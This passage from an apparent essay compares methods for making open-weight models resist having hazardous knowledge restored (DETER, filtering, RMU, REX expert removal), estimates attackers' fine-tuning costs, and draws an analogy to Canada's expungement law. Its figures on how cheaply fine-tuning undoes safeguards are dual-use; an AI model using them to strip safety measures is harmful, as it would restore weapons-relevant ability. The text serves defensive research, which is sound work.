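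$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \text{Step}\big(\theta_{\text{old}},\; \nabla F(\theta_{\text{old}}),\; c\,\eta\big)$$

$\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the weights before and after one suppression step. $F$ is the gradient-ascent loss on the removed documents, and the program uses its gradient, $\nabla F$, to change the weights in a way that lowers that loss. It scales each change by $\eta$, the learning rate of ordinary training at that point, multiplied by the suppression strength $c$. If the program takes several suppression steps in a row, each starts from the result of the last. Ordinary training then continues from the new weights.

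In the main experiments, one suppression step followed every 50 ordinary training steps, which added about 2% to the computation. Gradient ascent can wreck a finished model, but here ordinary training resumes after each suppression step and maintains the model's other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other suppression losses on a small model, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general performance.

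A training program normally keeps a running record of recent changes and uses it to work out the next one. DETER keeps separate records for ordinary training and suppression. When the two shared a record, the model got far worse at biology and was no harder to fine-tune.

Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because even small models learn a measurable amount of it, and biology is close enough to show whether the suppression spreads too far. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text, from a set of educational web pages and trained models of four sizes on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a medical research database. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting other PubMed text. Token-level filtering hides individual medical words as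 well as whole passages. The RMU models were also trained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token-level filtering | RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

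At the largest size, recovery took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering, and 14 times as much as with RMU. The DETER model's general performance was close to the unfiltered model's, although it lost some ability in biology. DETER's advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest. They have not shown that the trend continues in bigger models or holds for a truly hazardous subject.

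A model can also match the unfiltered model on PubMed text without recovering its medical knowledge, because fine-tuning on research papers teaches style as well as content. The 521-million-parameter model trained on filtered data reached the target after 0.12 million tokens, but answered medical questions no better than before. The DETER model of the same size had improved on these questions when it reached the target, but was still well behind the unfiltered model. $R$ may therefore understate how hard it is to recover useful medical ability, whichever method the developer used.

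DETER's advantage over token-level filtering on medical questions disappeared when Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the largest models to about 16 million tokens.

### What recovery costs an attacker

Making recovery 20 times more expensive can still be a small obstacle if it cost very little to begin with. The 2.09 million tokens needed to undo DETER come to about 51 training steps, or 0.010% of the text used in pretraining. Processing a token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so if the same percentages held for a model that cost $10 million to pretrain, an attacker would pay about $1,000 to undo DETER, compared with about $50 to undo filtering.

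Undoing DETER takes more computing in larger models. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, the number of tokens needed grew 5.4 times and the computing per token grew about 9 times, so the total grew about 49 times. But the computing used for pretraining grew about 83 times, because the larger model also trained on more text. Recovery therefore fell from 0.017% to 0.010% of pretraining computing.

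*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered models at about $200, and argues that any such cost will fall. Each year, hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better training methods bring the combined improvement to about 4.2 times. To keep recovery above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to undo today at the slower rate ($10{,}000 \times 1.4^3$) and about $740,000 at the faster one ($10{,}000 \times 4.2^3$). The faster rate may be too pessimistic, since some of the progress comes from better designs for new models, which don't make it cheaper to fine-tune an old one. Even at the slower rate, undoing the safeguard would have to cost more than a hundred times the $200 estimate.

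An attacker needs suitable text as well as computing power, and that text may be harder to find for weapons than for medicine. Finding it is a bigger obstacle if the developer filtered the training data, because the attacker has to supply knowledge the model may never have had. If the developer only suppressed the knowledge, as with TAR, harmless text may be enough to restore it.

Fine-tuning also takes skill, although the forum post argues that this barrier is weakening because AI agents can do more and more of the engineering. As with any open-weight model, one skilled group can do all the work and share the result with everyone else.

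An attacker can also avoid the cost of undoing the safeguard by using a comparable model without it, if one is available. The cost of training a new model further limits what an attacker would spend on undoing the safeguard, and that cost falls each year. The forum post estimates that Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, cost about $10 million to train. At the faster rate, a similar model would cost about $32,000 four years later. A developer can make its own model more expensive to alter, but it can't control these alternatives.

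### Attacks nobody has tried

A test of tamper resistance gives at best an upper limit on the cost of recovering a capability, because somebody may find a cheaper attack than any the researchers tried. Glarou and Jaggi searched through many fine-tuning settings to find the fastest, but they did not try every other way of altering a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations at much lower cost.

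Qi and colleagues compare honest claims about such safeguards to the ratings of household safes. One rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly say which attacks its safeguard withstood and for how long. Unlike a burglar, who has to finish before the owner comes home, somebody with a copy of the weights can keep trying for years.

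### Whom a higher cost might stop

Defenders of these methods can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that the safeguards they broke may still make attacks harder for some people. Those with little expertise probably have the most to gain from a model's help, and a difficult fine-tuning job is more likely to stop them than to stop a well-equipped laboratory. A delay of a year or two could also give governments time to strengthen other defences against biological attacks.

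This reply is reasonable, but it holds only if nobody shares a recovered model. The price may also deter the wrong people, since, as noted in the forum post, anyone who can pay to produce a biological weapon in a laboratory may not care about another $10,000.

The case for such defences is stronger when recovery is accidental. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. When they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 afterwards for complying with harmful requests, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the defence kept the score below 0.82. Such a defence might keep a hospital from accidentally removing the safeguard when it fine-tunes a model on its appointment letters, but would hardly slow someone who wanted to remove it.

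Tamper resistance may also be more useful for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, because the provider can limit how much training each customer does. With a limit of one million tokens, a customer using the attacks Glarou and Jaggi tried could not have brought their largest DETER model back to the level of the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The same limit would not have protected the model that relied on filtering alone, because retraining it to that level took only 100,000 tokens.

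## Erasing instead of sealing

Tamper resistance would matter much less if a model's weights held no dangerous knowledge to recover. Removing that knowledge is comparable to expungement in Canadian law, which destroys a conviction record instead of setting it apart.

### The Expungement Act

Canada's *Expungement of Historically Unjust Convictions Act* (2018) followed the Prime Minister's apology to LGBTQ Canadians in November 2017. It first covered convictions for consensual sex between same-sex partners under old offences such as gross indecency and buggery. Since an amendment in February 2023, its schedule has also listed offences related to bawdy-houses (mainly brothels), indecent acts and shows, and abortion.

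Expungement leaves the Parole Board far less discretion than a record suspension does. The applicant doesn't have to wait or show good conduct. The Board must order expungement unless it finds evidence that the case fails the criteria for that offence, or that the conduct is still a crime. Relatives can apply on behalf of someone who has died, which suggests that expungement is meant to do more than help people find work.

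After an order, the RCMP and any federal department with a record of the conviction must destroy or remove it. This duty overrides the laws that protect government archives. But the Act only provides for courts and local police to be told of the order, and does not require them to destroy anything. It also exempts the application documents from destruction. A person whom the law treats as never convicted may therefore still be named in a courthouse file and in the Board's papers.

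Very few people have used the Act. In the Act's first three years, the Board received 41 applications and cleared nine people's convictions, according to Queen's University's *Pride and prejudice*. Of 37 applications up to January 2021, the Board returned 27, mostly because the convictions were not on the list, and refused one because the conduct was still a crime, according to a government answer on openparliament.ca. Lengthening the list has not obviously increased use of the Act. Medicine Hat News reported that the RCMP held about 18,597 records related to bawdy-houses and indecent acts and 67 abortion convictions, and that the Board expected about 2,500 requests. In 2024-2025 the Parole Board of Canada received 11 applications, returned nine as ineligible and had yet to process the other two.

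### The cannabis dispute

In 2019 Parliament had to choose between sealing and erasing convictions for simple possession of cannabis, which was legal by then. The Liberal government proposed record suspensions with no fee or waiting period. Murray Rankin, a New Democrat MP, had introduced a bill to expunge the convictions instead. Parliament passed the government's bill.

Ministers argued that expungement was for convictions under laws that should never have existed because they violated people's basic rights, as the bans on gay sex had. They considered the cannabis ban outdated but not unjust in that way. Supporters of expungement replied that police had enforced the ban disproportionately against Black and Indigenous people, so it had been unjust in practice. They also objected that a suspended conviction still exists and can be reinstated.

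The Expungement Act reflects the government's distinction. The cabinet can add an offence to the schedule only if the conduct is no longer a crime and the cabinet considers that making it a crime was a "historical injustice". Cannabis possession met the first condition, but the two sides disagreed about whether it met the second.

Neither remedy reached many people. According to HuffPost, the government had estimated that up to 250,000 people could be eligible for a cannabis suspension, but the Parole Board of Canada had received only 436 applications by April 2020. By March 2021 it had granted 395 and rejected 251 as ineligible or incomplete. In CTV News' *Fewer than 400 people pardoned under new system*, the Toronto lawyer Paul Lewin says the programme covered fewer people than expected. Ganjapreneur's *Canada has issued few pardons for cannabis crimes* gives a later total of 845 and puts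 the government's estimate of those eligible at only 10,000. In 2024-2025 the Board received 117 applications and ordered 80 suspensions from them. Removing the fee and the wait evidently did not lead many people to apply.

### A test for erasing

These two cases suggest erasing information when nobody has a legitimate future use for it. An employer learns nothing about risk from a 1965 conviction for gross indecency between consenting men. A theft conviction may still matter to someone hiring a cashier, so Canada seals the record instead of erasing it.

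The test covers only part of Canadian law, which also considers whether a conviction was a historical injustice. An old conviction for possessing cannabis is also of little use to an employer, but Parliament kept the records because it did not consider the ban a historical injustice. Because expungement is partly a judgement about the past, relatives can also request it for the dead. A dangerous capability involves no past injustice to correct, so only the question about future use applies to AI.

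Few dangerous capabilities would pass this test everywhere. A detailed recipe for a nerve agent comes close to passing, but virology and hacking skills have many legitimate uses. The answer may still differ between copies of a model. A vetted vaccine laboratory may need a hosted model with virology knowledge, while the developer of an open-weight model can't check who will use it. For a public copy, it is better to ask whether people with a good reason to use the knowledge could get it from a custodian instead.

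### Filtering documents

The most direct way to erase a subject is to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues searched every training document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model that the researchers had trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The classifier could let through a reminder to cover your cough, for example, even though the text mentioned pathogens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

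The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main training data. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final stage, when the model learns from higher-quality text. This reduced the share of documents removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' performance outside biology. On the hazardous biology questions in cloze format, which give no answer options, the filtered models scored at about chance level. On multiple-choice questions, before any tampering, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than one treated with circuit breaking.

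Filtering did much better once people could change the weights. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise their scores on the hazardous questions, whereas it soon undid circuit breaking. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its appointment letters would therefore be unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

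O'Brien and colleagues' result of 300 million tokens may not conflict with Glarou and Jaggi's finding that about 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, which is closer to what an attacker needs. The studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes.

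O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms, since somebody who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a suitable collection, while the computing for 10,000 steps might cost roughly $200. However, nobody has measured how good the text would have to be, and if one collection leaked, other attackers could use it without having to create their own.

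### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology, with help from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

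This is a serious weakness because many AI systems can find and read a paper on the web instead of recalling it from training. An old newspaper story can similarly weaken an expungement, but it tells readers about only one person, while a model can combine a paper with everything else it has learned about biology.

In this test, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely solved the problem, because the model had trouble using hazardous text even when it was in the prompt. Filtering and suppression therefore work better together than either alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, all the defences failed.

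Filtering also works better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data did not consistently make models more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A model can learn to insult people from almost any text, because doing so requires no special knowledge.

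### Filtering individual words

Removing whole documents can discard useful text, because a long article may contain only a few dangerous sentences. It can also miss short dangerous passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English documents.

The token-level filter flags individual words or parts of words. In one version, the model still reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, the training program also replaces them with a blank marker, which hides more but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

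They tested both versions on medicine, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The blank-marker version left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, leaving the largest model level with an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

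In the largest model, the blank-marker version also took about 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, compared with only about 1.5 times for document filtering. How a developer filters may therefore matter as much as whether it filters. But these ratios, like Glarou and Jaggi's, are based on how well models predict medical text, not on useful medical skill.

### Masking and distillation

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues proposed in December 2025, leaves dangerous documents in the training data but stores what a model learns from them in a designated group of weights. These are the only weights the documents change during pretraining, and the developer later deletes them. GRAM is similar but keeps its modules so that a provider can switch them on. Rathi and Radford note that such methods could in principle handle missing labels better.

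Lee and colleagues distilled a model into a fresh one, leaving most of the suppressed knowledge behind in the old weights. With this method, a developer does not have to find every dangerous document in the original training data. Their new models had at most 500 million parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work at commercial size.

Filtering, masking and distillation into a fresh model all require training a model from scratch, which is a large expense for a company that already has a finished model it wants to publish.

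### Cutting knowledge out of a finished model

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), a method that starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. REX moves hazardous knowledge into extra experts, then removes those experts from the public copy.

The developer first finds the existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. For each expert $i$, it calculates

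$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}}$$

where $f_i^{\text{harm}}$ is how often the router chooses that expert for hazardous text, and $f_i^{\text{std}}$ is how often it chooses it for general text. If the router picks one expert for 9% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones, the difference is 7 points. An expert it picks for 12% and 11% scores only 1 point, because it is busy with everything. The developer copies the eight experts with the largest differences in each layer and adds the copies to the model. It also weakens the originals, so that they compete less with the copies for hazardous text.

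The model then trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones. While the model processes general text, the training program blocks the new experts, so the model uses only the old ones. Because the old experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, the hazardous knowledge in them gradually fades.

The router also has to learn where to send each kind of text. One part of the training penalises it for sending the new experts too little hazardous text or too much general text:

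$$P_{\text{hazardous}} = a\,\max(0,\ s_{\min} - s), \qquad P_{\text{general}} = b\,\max(0,\ s - s_{\max})$$

Here $s$ is the average share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts, $s_{\min}$ is the minimum share for hazardous text, and $s_{\max}$ is the maximum for general text. $a$ and $b$ set the size of the two penalties. If the minimum were 0.5 and the new experts received 0.3, the penalty would be $0.2a$, and it would fall to zero once their share reached 0.5. Another penalty keeps the router from selecting the new experts for general text. In the biology tests, this training raised the new experts' share of hazardous text from 17–27% to 65–76%.

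The developer next cuts out the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to what remains. It then puts the experts back, fine-tunes the whole model to follow instructions, and cuts the experts out again before publishing. It keeps the full model for approved users.

### How much REX removes

The original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2% on the biology part of WMDP. Removing the new experts lowered the score to 62.9%, and the light RMU lowered it further to 32.4%. Putting the experts back raised it to 80.8%, so they evidently held much of what the public copy lacked.

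The effect of the cut depends on which experts are removed, not only on how many. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the biology score to 64.3%, while removing the same number of ordinary experts left it at about 79%.

The researchers then fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material. The recovered shares in the table are calculated from these versions' scores, with the original 83.2% as the reference.

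| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Recovered share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RMU baseline | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
| REX's light RMU, without the cut | 41.6% | 78.8% | 89% |
| REX, fine-tuned after the final cut | 32.4% | 63.0% | 60% |
| REX, fine-tuned whole and then cut | 32.4% | 42.8% | 20% |

The last row is the paper's main result. In all six combinations of model and subject, REX also kept scores lower after fine-tuning than every baseline that had not badly damaged the model. But Intern-S2 recovered more than Qwen3.5 did, and its biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

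But the 42.8% applies only if the developer does the fine-tuning before publishing the model. The new experts are still in place at that stage and absorb much of what the model relearns, so removing them removes that knowledge too. The public copy lacks these experts, so the 63.0% is a better guide to what somebody who downloads it could recover. Even this may be too low, because the fine-tuning included no biology. The researchers did not test an attacker who trained the model on virology papers.

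The 63.0% is also almost exactly the score after the cut and before RMU, and the same is true of Intern-S2. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning undid the RMU step but not the effect of the cut. Gemma 4, the third model, stayed well below that level, so the two steps' effects can't always be separated this clearly. For Qwen3.5, the cut removed about a third of the model's score above guessing, and most of the rest of the drop was suppression.

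### An erased copy and a sealed copy

Despite this weakness, REX lets a developer erase knowledge from the copy of the model it publishes and seal the same knowledge in the copy it keeps, an option that Canadian law does not have. A vaccine laboratory could use the full model through the developer's service, under access rules like those for a vulnerable sector check, while anyone could download the reduced version.

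This is better than choosing one remedy for every copy. Publishing a model with suppressed virology gives everyone the sealed material, while erasing the virology from every copy takes it away from the laboratory. The Expungement Act can also leave one copy of a record after officials destroy another, but only because it does not oblige courts to destroy their files. A developer can keep different copies deliberately and choose who gets each one.

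For now the pairing is partial, because much of the hazardous knowledge in REX's public copy is suppressed rather than erased. A developer could come closer to full erasure by training the public model on filtered data and keeping a separate full model, but this would require a second training run. GRAM would avoid most of that extra training if the developer used it from the start.

The pairing still depends on the custodian. Putting the experts that REX removes back into the public copy restores nearly all of the lost score. If someone stole and published those experts, anyone with the public copy could put them back. A developer would therefore have to guard them as carefully as the full model.

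### What erasing misses and what it costs

Erasing works only as well as the labels that identify what to erase. The Expungement Act lists offences by section number, in versions of the *Criminal Code* going back to 1892, so an official can look up whether a conviction qualifies. Training documents have no such numbers, and Rathi and Radford's best token classifier labelled text imperfectly, scoring 0.894 on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They found that labelling errors made filtering noticeably weaker, but that a developer with enough computing to make up for the lost material could compensate by removing more borderline text.

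Removing more text also removes more useful science. In tests on Intern-S2, the copy that REX had cut and cleaned scored 68.2% on biology and health subjects in MMLU, compared with 85.8% for a model given only the light RMU. On all other subjects the two were within about a point of each other, so a general benchmark would barely show a loss that a medical student might notice. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the same biology explains how a virus spreads and how a vaccine works.

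People can also teach the model the erased material again from public sources, by fine-tuning it or putting papers in the prompt. No developer can prevent this, because the knowledge exists outside the model. Erasing still makes the attacker find and understand the material, which may be the hardest part for a novice. It helps least with subjects that textbooks explain well and most with scattered or little-known details.

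Finally, a model without dangerous knowledge is less useful for defence. A small hospital that runs an open-weight model to check its software would lose much of the benefit if the developer had removed everything about hacking. The hospital could apply for access to the full hosted model, but the provider might refuse, or the hospital might have to send it confidential data.

A filtered model can still recognise a subject it hasn't learned. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The blank-marker version refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more questions on other subjects. But the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing areas of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer that filtered out virology might therefore get a model that could decline every question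 about viruses but could not reliably tell a nurse's question about measles from an attempt to make a virus more contagious.
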